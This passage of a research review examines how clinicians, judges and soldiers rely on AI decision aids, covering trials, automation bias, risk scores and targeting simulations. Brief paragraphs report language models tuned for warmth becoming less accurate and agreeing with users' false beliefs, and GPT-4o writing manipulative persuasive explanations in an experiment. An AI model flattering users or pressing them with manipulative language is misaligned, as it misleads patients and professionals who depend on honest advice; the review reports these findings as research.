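In the first experiment, "trust" means how accurate people thought the information was. Since the words were otherwise the same, speech made the information seem more accurate without making it more accurate. That could lead people to rely too much on a talking aid, but the experiment did not test whether they would act on what they heard.

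A human-like manner helped most clearly when the search engine expressed doubt in the first person. People then agreed with it less and were right more often, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. This poses a problem for Shneiderman's view that machines should avoid the first person. But impersonal doubt had similar, weaker effects, and a significant result for only one wording does not prove that the two differ. An aid could also express doubt as a percentage, as the tool-like message about kidney failure did.

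An AI's expressions of doubt help only if they appear more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Suppose an AI gets 20 of 100 scans wrong, and expresses doubt about 12 of those and 8 of the 80 it gets right. A radiologist who rechecks only the 20 doubtful scans could catch 12 errors. If the AI expressed doubt about 20 scans at random, they would contain only 4 errors on average. If it expressed doubt about every scan, that would not help her decide which ones to recheck.

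A 2025 study by Mark Steyvers and colleagues tested whether the wording of a language model's explanation could convey how likely its answer was to be right. People who read the models' standard explanations overestimated how often the models were right, and longer explanations made them more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. When the researchers reworded the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, which the standard wording had not conveyed, people's estimates became more accurate.

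More forceful language seems to have little effect on people's decisions. Marusich and colleagues had GPT-4o write its explanations in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style, using only cases in which the prediction stayed the same across all three styles. The more persuasive styles did not make people follow the AI more often or reliably change their accuracy. The extremely persuasive explanations, which contained exaggerated and manipulative language, slowed people down. Participants may have recognised the attempt to persuade them.

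### Personas and apparent feelings

Making an AI seem more like a person does not always make people trust it more. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* reports experiments with 3,500 people in ten countries, in which some human-like design choices that increased trust in Brazil reduced it in Japan. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a persona tested in one country will have the same effect in another.

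People also distinguish between an AI that seems intelligent and one that seems to have feelings. In a 2025 experiment by Clara Colombatto and colleagues, 410 people rated a language model's mental capacities and then decided whether to revise their answers on its advice. Participants took its advice more often if they considered it more intelligent, and less often if they thought it more capable of experiences such as emotion. These are correlations, so they do not show what would happen if a designer made an aid sound more emotional.

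A human-like appearance may matter more after an aid starts to fail. In a 2016 experiment by Ewart de Visser and colleagues, people received advice on number patterns from a computer, an animated character or a person, and the advice became less accurate over time. Trust in the more human-like advisers fell more slowly. Slower loss of trust could keep a radiologist from giving up on a good aid after one mistake, but it would be harmful if the aid had stopped working properly at her hospital. The experiment predates chatbots based on language models, which may have changed what people expect of a machine that talks.

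Changing an AI's manner may also change its advice. Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained five language models to sound warmer and more empathetic, and the models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on tasks that included medical questions. The warmer models were also more likely to agree with users' false beliefs, especially when users said they were sad. An experiment that holds the advice fixed cannot detect this effect, so a hospital that wants a warmer aid would have to retest its accuracy.

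## What trials with doctors show

Few trials measure both how often doctors are right without a decision aid and how they respond when its advice is right or wrong. Even fewer vary how human-like the aid is, so when doctors do better with a chatbot, it is often unclear whether they benefited from its accuracy or from the way it explained its advice.

### Language models as medical advisers

The best-known early trial, which Ethan Goh and colleagues published in 2024, found little benefit from giving physicians GPT-4. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases using either conventional reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports median scores of 74% without GPT-4 and 76% with it. The adjusted difference was 2 percentage points, and the data were compatible with effects from a loss of 4 points to a gain of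 8. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than either group, so the physicians had access to a more accurate system but made little use of it.

Goh and colleagues then studied decisions about tests and treatment. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians worked through five cases based on real patients, receiving information in stages as they would in a hospital. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, but they also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may explain some of the gain.

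Later trials found larger gains. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* tested 60 physicians in Pakistan who had been trained in AI. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) tested two ways for clinicians to work with an AI as a collaborator. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), family doctors talked to simulated patients while an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses, brief reasons and questions to ask. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), doctors worked on difficult kidney cases with suggestions from GPT-5.

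| Participants | Accuracy without AI | Accuracy with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 60 physicians in Pakistan | 42.6% | 71.4% |
| 70 clinicians, two ways of working | 75% | 82% and 85% |
| 13 family doctors in Spain | 62.3% | 74.6% |
| 97 doctors, mostly kidney specialists | 37.2% | 57.5% |

The rows are not directly comparable. The Spanish and kidney trials counted an answer as right if any of a doctor's three diagnoses was correct. The Spanish doctors without AI also could not look anything up, which makes the AI seem more useful than it would be to a doctor with a textbook or a search engine. One of the Spanish study's three authors works for the company that makes the assistant.

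The kidney trial shows most clearly how doctors used the advice. Each doctor in the AI group gave up to three diagnoses, saw GPT-5's suggestion and could then revise the list. When the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, the doctor corrected the answer in 85 of 178 cases (48%) and left out the right diagnosis in the rest, despite having seen it. This is why doctors with GPT-5 scored 57.5%, while GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

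Before they saw any advice, doctors in the AI group answered correctly only 25.4% of the time, against 37.2% for doctors who worked without AI throughout. They may have made less effort because they knew help was coming. They also had less experience (a median of 10 years against 15), and chance may have played a part. The estimated benefit of AI is therefore 32 percentage points when measured against their own first answers, but 20 when measured against the other group.

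Unlike real patients, written cases present a tidy set of facts that point to a single diagnosis. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a review of 4,609 studies of language models in medicine, which found only 19 randomised trials among the studies that used real-world data. The models beat people in a third of the direct comparisons, and less often when the tasks were more realistic or the clinicians more experienced.

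### What happened to patients

The largest of these trials with real patients took place in 16 clinics run by Penda Health in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, see most patients there and often cannot consult anyone more senior. AI Consult, an aid built on GPT-4o, read their notes as they typed and gave written feedback without being asked, including red alerts when something looked wrong or harmful. Patients never saw the aid.

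In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly gave 52 officers access to AI Consult and had 51 work without it. They then followed 9,347 patients for 14 days. Experts judged that treatment had failed for 2.2% of patients whose officer had access to AI Consult and 2.0% of the other patients.

In the raw figures, failure was slightly more common in the AI group, but after adjustment the odds of failure were 23% lower in that group. The adjustment matters because the two groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic treated 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others, so a clinic with sicker patients could distort a simple comparison. The adjusted difference could still have been due to chance. The trial's estimates range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so a large benefit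 is unlikely but a small one is possible. Detecting a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions would have required more than 100,000 patients.

The records improved much more clearly. Experts who reviewed 2,000 consultations found that the odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were both about 1.7 times as high with the aid. Yet officers with the aid prescribed antibiotics for fever about as often as officers without it, and were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure or malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

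Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts. The experts rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Officers followed it fully in only 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officer's response justified in 28.4% of cases. Since nearly all of the advice was sound, failing to act on it fully was probably a bigger problem than trusting it too much.

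An aid can help one patient greatly and still barely change the average. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a Penda clinical officer, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest, a possible sign of a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her find the defect, which a specialist confirmed. "That child would have just gone home," she said. But treatment failed for only about one patient in 50, so there were few failures to prevent, and Penda already audited its officers' work regularly.

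Feedback from a language model can improve patient records without improving care much. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, health workers at two Nigerian clinics wrote a plan for each patient, received feedback from a language model and could then revise the plan. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who later read the notes preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the same patients in person saw little or no improvement. The academic physicians had only the notes, so they could have mistaken a more complete account for a more accurate one.

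### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

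Physicians offered unaltered AI recommendations scored 84.9% on a measure of diagnostic reasoning, and those offered flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points across all six cases. If the flawed recommendations lowered scores only in those three cases, the average drop in each was 28 points. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

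The course clearly did not fully protect physicians from bad advice. But every physician in the trial had access to AI, so the results do not show whether wrong advice was worse than no advice. In the earlier trial in Pakistan, physicians without AI scored 42.6%. The cases in that trial may have been harder, but a physician who scores 28 points lower with wrong advice than with good advice could still be doing as well as she would alone.

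*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists lost even more. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
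|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The suggestion was only a category on a standard scale, so a persuasive explanation can't have misled them.

A doctor can make the same mistake as an AI without having followed its advice. Cusacovich and colleagues could check for this because their assistant also produced diagnoses in consultations where doctors couldn't see them. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its mistake in 55.8% of consultations if the advice was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. Even if seeing the advice caused it, more than two-thirds of the matches in the visible group would have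 happened anyway, because doctors and the model tended to make the same mistakes on these deliberately difficult cases.

### Labels that outlast the evidence

In the trials above, doctors could not see how their patients fared before they finished. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled 30 of them "highly sensitive" to a new drug and 30 "lowly sensitive". The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked no better in one group than in the other.

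| | Experiment 1 (105 physicians) | Experiment 2 (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery without the drug | 20% | 70% |
| True effectiveness, from 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 55.7% | 36.8% |
| Judged effectiveness, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Judged effectiveness, "lowly sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |

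In the first experiment, the physicians made the labels look right by treating more of the "highly sensitive" patients. On average, they would have seen about 19 of those 30 patients recover, compared with 14 of the other 30. To notice that the labels were wrong, a physician had to compare only the patients she had treated, of whom 70% recovered in each group. About 13 "lowly sensitive" patients went without a drug that would have helped them as much as it helped the "highly sensitive" ones.

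The physicians' error is harder to excuse in the second experiment, because 70% of patients recovered whether or not the physician treated them. An average physician left about 19 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated and would have seen 13 of them recover. Yet physicians judged the useless drug fairly effective, and more effective for patients with the favourable label.

All the physicians saw labels, so the whole overestimate cannot be attributed to the AI. People often credit a treatment when most patients get better anyway. The labels did cause the gap of about 20 points between the two kinds of patient, but this may have little to do with AI. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern among members of the public without saying that an AI had made the classification. Deferring to the label was also more reasonable here than it would be in a clinic, because the physicians knew nothing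 else about the disease.

### Pathologists under time pressure

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied a routine task that people find hard: estimating the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample. Many genetic tests require a minimum percentage. If a pathologist overestimates it, the laboratory may test a sample with too few tumour cells to detect a mutation, and the patient may receive the wrong treatment.

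Twenty-eight experts, nearly all of them pathologists, estimated the percentage for 20 images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task with help from an AI. It gave its own estimate, marked the cells it had detected and showed example images, but did not explain the estimate in words. In each round, the experts had only ten seconds each for half of the images. The AI, a working system, was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

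With the AI, the average error in the experts' estimates fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had plenty of time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they did not. But one common genetic test depends on whether the sample contains at least 25% tumour cells. On that question, the experts switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one in 38 of 560 judgements (7%), and from a wrong answer to the AI's right one in 29. The AI therefore made this decision slightly worse, even though it made the estimates more accurate on average.

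The 7% figure understates how often wrong advice misled the experts, because it is a share of all 560 judgements, including those in which the AI was right or the expert was already wrong. But it may also include changes that the AI did not cause, since an expert who looks at the same image weeks later may well give a different estimate. No group repeated the task without AI, so we cannot tell from the study how many of the changes the AI caused.

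Time pressure did not make these reversals more common; there were 19 in each condition. But in those cases the experts' estimates were an average of 27.8 points from the truth when they were rushed, compared with 19.4 when they were not. Across all judgements, rushed experts also moved further towards the AI's estimate (0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48). More experienced experts moved less, so they missed some good advice as well as avoiding some bad advice.

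### What happens when the aid is gone

Doctors who rely on an aid for months may become worse at working without it. This worry drew wide attention after a 2025 study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues of four Polish centres that began using AI to spot polyps during colonoscopies in late 2021. The researchers measured how often experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in colonoscopies done without AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

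A fall of six points is large, and chance is unlikely to explain it. But the researchers compared two periods and did not randomise which doctors were exposed to AI, so other changes between the periods could have contributed. The centres carried out many more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 in all, and busier doctors may find fewer adenomas. Doctors using AI found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier rate. Since AI has usually raised detection in randomised trials, this suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed too.

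If AI caused the fall, the doctors may have lost skill, or they may just have been searching less actively because they were used to a machine doing it for them. In the second case, a reminder might quickly restore their performance. A similar cause could explain the weak first answers in the kidney trial, where the doctors had no time to lose any skill. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to randomly assign doctors to several months with or without AI, then test everyone without it more than once. Agweyu and colleagues cite the Polish study as one reason for research into designs that build doctors' skills.

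### How rare the AI's errors must be

Just as a doctor improves on an AI only by correcting more errors than she introduces, an AI improves on a doctor only if its advice corrects more of her answers than it spoils. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the AI is wrong, and *b* the share in which the doctor is right without it. Let *k* be the chance that she corrects a wrong answer when the AI is right, and *m* the chance that she gives up a right answer when the AI is wrong. If her errors are independent of the AI's, the aid helps when:

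(1 − *p*)(1 − *b*)*k* > *p* × *b* × *m*

The kidney trial supplies most of these numbers. The doctors' first answers were right 25.4% of the time, so *b* is 0.254, and they corrected 48% of the wrong answers that GPT-5 could have put right, so *k* is 0.48. To find *m*, we need to know how many right answers received wrong advice. Bentegeac and colleagues report that wrong advice led doctors to change one of 69 right answers to a wrong one, but the 69 appear to be all the initially right answers, including those that GPT-5 supported. GPT-5 was wrong in about 12% of the cases that the doctors had got wrong. If it was wrong equally often in the other cases, only about eight or nine right answers received wrong advice. One loss among them would make *m* about 0.12, but a single loss is far too little data to estimate *m* well.

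With these values, the aid would help as long as the AI was wrong in fewer than 92% of cases. This threshold is absurdly lenient because the doctors had so few right answers to lose. The next table keeps *k* at 48% and varies the other values. The last column uses 45% for *m*, roughly the proportion of right ratings that the most experienced radiologists lost in the mammogram experiment.

| Doctor right without the aid | Break-even AI error rate if *m* is 12% | Break-even AI error rate if *m* is 45% |
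|---|---|---|
| 25% | 92% | 76% |
| 60% | 73% | 41% |
| 90% | 31% | 11% |
| 98% | 8% | 2% |

Most trials use hard cases, like those in the top rows, which favour the aid. Much of a doctor's work is closer to the bottom rows, where an AI that is wrong one time in 20 could do more harm than good if the doctor readily defers to it. If changing a right answer to a wrong one does three times as much harm as leaving a wrong answer uncorrected, *m* has to be multiplied by three.

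An aid can improve these odds by commenting only when it detects a possible mistake. The officers at Penda were presumably right less often in the consultations that triggered a red alert than in the rest, so those consultations belong nearer the top of the table. An aid that comments on every case gives a good doctor many more chances to abandon a right answer.

The AI aid led the pathologists to change 38 correct answers to wrong ones and 29 wrong answers to correct ones. For the aid to break even, the odds of an AI error would have had to be about a quarter lower. For example, if the AI was wrong about the 25% threshold in 30% of images, its error rate would have had to fall to about 25%.

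### What human-like explanations added

None of these calculations depends on whether the AI resembles a person. Physicians followed wrong labels from an AI that gave no reasons, and pathologists shifted their estimates towards a wrong number. The language models in the diagnostic trials wrote fluently, but those trials did not compare them with an equally accurate aid that gave only an answer.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from scans and short descriptions. Some worked alone. The others saw one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The ranges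 in the table show how the results varied with whether the explanation was correct.

| | Answer only | Ranked list | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's first choice was right | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| Radiologists followed right advice | 81–90% | 75–88% | 91–94% |
| Radiologists followed wrong advice | 25–31% | 63–80% | 30% |
| Gain in accuracy over working alone | 5.0 points | 2.5 points | 12.2 points |

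Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that it helps physicians spot and correct the model's errors. The figures fit that conclusion when the reasoning is compared with the ranked list, but not when it is compared with the bare answer, because radiologists followed wrong advice about equally often in those two cases. The reasoning seems instead to have made them more willing to accept correct advice.

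Doctors learn to diagnose by weighing several possible conditions against one another, and the ranked list is the format closest to this. Radiologists who saw the list were also the most likely to give the AI's wrong first choice as their own diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of diagnoses that are not on it. The evidence is thin, because GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first in only seven cases with the list and four with the step-by-step reasoning, and the cases were not all the same.

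Radiologists did better with step-by-step reasoning partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it had to reason in steps. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three kinds of advice were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. In those cases, radiologists scored 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the answer alone and 77.6% without AI. However, an analysis that kept all the cases and adjusted for GPT-4's accuracy still favoured the reasoning. A hospital could find out how much the explanation itself contributes by having the model reason in steps and showing some radiologists only the final answer.

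## What studies of courts and the military show

Judges and soldiers often never learn whether they were right, whereas a radiologist who misses a tumour may find out when the patient falls ill. When a judge keeps a defendant in jail before trial, no one can see whether the defendant would have missed a hearing or committed a new crime if released. On a disputed point of law, two good judges can reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

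"Better judgement" can therefore mean applying the rules correctly, treating similar cases alike, predicting what someone will do, or giving the right weight to mercy and safety. An aid can improve one of these and worsen another. For example, using a score that predicts reoffending well may lead to long sentences for young people, whom many judges consider less to blame.

### One war crimes appeal, decided by judges, students and AI

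In 2016, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 American federal judges decided an appeal based on a real war crimes case. A general had been convicted of aiding atrocities by supporting the army that committed them. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he had specifically directed his help towards the crimes.

Each judge saw one of two real precedents, one supporting upholding the conviction and the other supporting reversing it. The defendant was either a remorseful man who had worked for reconciliation after the war or an unrepentant one who mocked the tribunal. His attitude after the war had no obvious bearing on the legal question. Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 law students, and Posner and Saran gave it to OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 times in *Judge AI* (2026).

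| | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of upholding the conviction when precedent favoured reversal | +15 points | −32 points | −22 points |
| Change when the defendant was unsympathetic | +35 points | +1 point | −6 points |
| Upheld a sympathetic defendant's conviction when precedent supported it | 40% | 91% | 100% |

GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, as the students did. The judges were swayed by sympathy and had no reliable tendency to follow precedent. If anything, they tended to go against it, though that may be chance in such a small group. The precedents were also persuasive rather than binding, so a judge could lawfully depart from them.

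Nobody in any group mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. The judges' explanations were therefore unfaithful in the same sense as a chatbot's explanation that leaves out a hint. In three cases, a judge's reasons even supported the opposite of the judge's decision, which never happened with GPT-4o. (The judges had only an hour.)

Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. When they told it to take sympathy into account, it still did not, and it also stopped reliably following precedent. When they told it to reason as a legal realist, who considers morality and policy as well as rules, it found moral and policy reasons for the same result. Sympathy made a difference only when they asked it to assess the lower court's decision as a legal scholar. They describe this as more like a human judge, but they also report that GPT-4o became more likely to approve the sympathetic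 defendant's conviction, the opposite of sympathy's effect on the judges.

They then repeated the experiment with six other models and different randomness settings. In 12 of 14 repeats, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges', though not always close. Gemini 3 Pro's rates of upholding the conviction differed from the students' by an average of 33 points, compared with 11 for GPT-4o in the original experiment. GPT-4.1 came within 7 points of the judges at one setting, but at another it tended to do the opposite of what precedent indicated. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

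Some of the newer models did respond to sympathy. Posner and Saran suggest GPT-4o missed the cues because it read summaries of the longest documents. This is unlikely, because the details about the defendant's character were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

### Whether the less human judge is the better one

A *Washington Post* column quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* concluded that the experiment shows either the judges' "manifest fallibility" or "their superior wisdom".

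The case for the AI is that a conviction should not depend on whether the defendant is likeable. A later experiment also supports this case. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, judges deciding which jurisdiction's law applied to a dispute were inconsistent and sometimes made errors, while the AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes.

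Posner and Saran nevertheless lean towards the judges. They argue that laws are incomplete and that judges who depart from a rule can prevent results the public would find absurd or unjust. They also consider it decisive that GPT-4o decided as the students did, because few people would want students to replace judges.

That last argument is weak. A learner may keep to the speed limit more strictly than an experienced driver and still be the worse driver, but speeding isn't part of what makes the experienced driver better. The students may have been better than the judges at ignoring an irrelevant fact and worse at much else that judges do. The argument from incomplete laws is stronger in general, but it is hard to apply here. If remorse was a good reason to reverse the conviction, the judges could have cited it, and others could then have disputed it.

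Posner and Saran accept that there is no objective standard for who judged better. GPT-4o did better by the standard of following precedent and ignoring irrelevant facts, but the experiment did not measure whether the results were just. It also tested AI as a replacement for judges, so it cannot show what a judge would do after reading the model's opinion.

Some judges already consult chatbots. For a 2024 opinion, the federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked a language model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping". Kieffaber (2025) compares the opinion to the chess computer Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen reject the hope that using language models this way will make judges more objective.

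### Risk scores in real courts

American courts have used simpler aids for years. The Public Safety Assessment scores the risk that an arrested person, if released, will miss a court date or commit a new crime. In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, judges received the assessment in only some cases. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the scores came with an overall recommendation that judges were free to ignore. Judges always had a police officer's sworn account of the incident and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job, family and ties to the area.

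Measuring whether the scores improved decisions is difficult because nobody knows how a person held on bail would have behaved if released without it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) shows how random assignment gets round part of this problem. Suppose each group contains 1,000 people (the numbers here are invented):

| | Judge without the score | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
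| Released without cash bail | 700 | 720 |
| Of these, committed a new crime | 70 | 65 |
| Of these, did not | 630 | 655 |

Assignment to the groups was random, so both contain about the same number of people, *g*, who would stay out of trouble if released. The judge imposed bail unnecessarily on *g* − 630 people without the score and on *g* − 655 with it, so the score prevented 25 unnecessary bail orders, whatever *g* is. It also prevented five releases that would have led to a crime. This method cannot fully determine how well the score would do on its own, because following it might mean releasing people whom judges never released.

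The real scores changed much less. In the early data, Kosuke Imai and colleagues found that the scores had little overall effect on judges' decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Judges who saw the scores seemed to be more lenient towards women and stricter with high-risk men, which would widen the existing gap between the sexes, but the scores had little effect on racial differences. The 2024 analysis found that the recommendations did not make bail decisions more accurate, and that following them automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to a judge. It would also have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often on non-white people than on white people. Judges may have done better partly because they knew things about each case that the score left out.

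*Triage Score* (2026) extends this work to another randomised trial of the same assessment and compares the judge alone, the judge with the score and the score alone. It also notes that "release" here means only that the judge did not require cash bail, so a person may remain in jail for other reasons.

Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing shows why accuracy may be the wrong test of a decision aid. The state told judges that the scores were meant to reduce the prison population. Stevenson and Doleac, in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that people with high scores received longer sentences and people with low scores shorter ones, and that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. In the final version, published in 2024, they found no detectable improvement in public safety or reduction in imprisonment. An abstract for a talk by Stevenson, in the Harvard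 Data Science Initiative's *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (2021), also reports racial disparities in the scores.

Judges systematically departed from the recommendations, especially for young defendants. Young people reoffend more often, so they receive high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. In simulations, Stevenson and Doleac found that strictly following the recommendations would have reduced imprisonment but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

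A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high risk score may believe the forecast but reject the recommendation because she thinks punishment should also depend on blame. Counting her decision as underreliance would treat a disagreement about the purpose of sentencing as a mistake about risk.

### Experience with AI and willingness to follow it

Military decisions often allow much less time. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; published in a journal in 2024), Horowitz and Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries seven or ten seconds to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. In most rounds, participants then saw advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

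Horowitz and Kahn expected people with a little experience of AI to rely on it most, because they know enough to feel confident but not enough to see its limits. Their model's estimates of how often people switched after AI advice fit this pattern:

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
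| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The right-hand column is uncertain because only 25 people answered both knowledge questions correctly. Switching also differs from overreliance, since someone who switches after correct advice has used it well. The study compared different people at one time, so it does not show that teaching a person about AI would move them along the curve.

People changed their answers more often on a human's advice than on an AI's when the adviser was said to have "undergone extensive testing and training", but the reverse was true when the adviser was said to be still in training.

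Horowitz (2026) suggests that automation bias may become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. But if the curve does describe how people learn, a short introductory course could at first make soldiers who know nothing about AI rely on it more.

### Random advice about whom to kill

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested the effect of uninformative advice in a simulated drone mission. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall which mark it had. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer at random, and they could change it before deciding whether to fire a missile.

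| | Experiment 1 (135 people) | Experiment 2 (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Initial answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Participants' trust in the robot was misplaced, but it was less foolish than the figures suggest. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, and they could have noticed that it disagreed with them half the time. A perfect adviser would disagree with someone who was right on 72% of images only 28% of the time. But participants rated their confidence at about 55%, and someone who is almost guessing would expect even a perfect adviser to disagree about half the time. They also never learned which answers were right.

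The robot's human-likeness made little difference. In the first experiment, a life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than the same robot on a screen. In the second, participants changed their answer after 67.9% of disagreements with a humanoid that talked and gestured, 68.9% with a talking machine that did not look human, and 65.1% with the same machine when it gave its verdicts only as text. Any effect seems to come from conversation rather than a human body, which fits the finding that adding speech to text made information seem more accurate. The three or four points between the talking machines and the text-only one could still matter over thousands of decisions, but participants changed their answer after about two-thirds of disagreements even when the machine used only text.

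Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real military procedures and that future studies should include people with relevant expertise. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) used a task closer to real procedures and participants with more relevant expertise. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked on command exercises with either a human adviser or a robot with a human-like face. They then had to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in a fictional war. Sacrificing every civilian would result in 4 million deaths in total, and sacrificing every soldier would result in 6 million.

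Cadets made a choice, read a human or robot adviser's recommendation to minimise total deaths, and then chose again. The human changed the choices of 10 of 21 cadets and the robot those of 20 of 41. Some cadets wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, but the robot's advice changed choices about as often as the human's.

The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of the 30 who had moved changed their choice again. About two-thirds of all cadets ended where they had started, and most of the rest made a final choice that was more protective of civilians. Since the advice to protect civilians always came last, it is unclear whether the cadets' views had changed or they were still responding to it. The study was also too small to rule out a moderate difference between the robot and the human. Like the study of analysts and their coding agent, it measured influence rather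 than error, because there was no correct number of civilians to sacrifice.

### What is known about two military failures

In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries killed three people on their own side in two accidents. Horowitz and Kahn blame failures in the system's automated tracking and in its ability to tell friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles, along with human mistakes and an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. People relied on the Patriot in this way even though it had no human-like manner to inspire trust. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) use air defence incidents as one of three case studies of how automation bias can undermine human oversight.

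Much less is settled about a strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reported that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and attributed them to an American airstrike. In September, The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that the American military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

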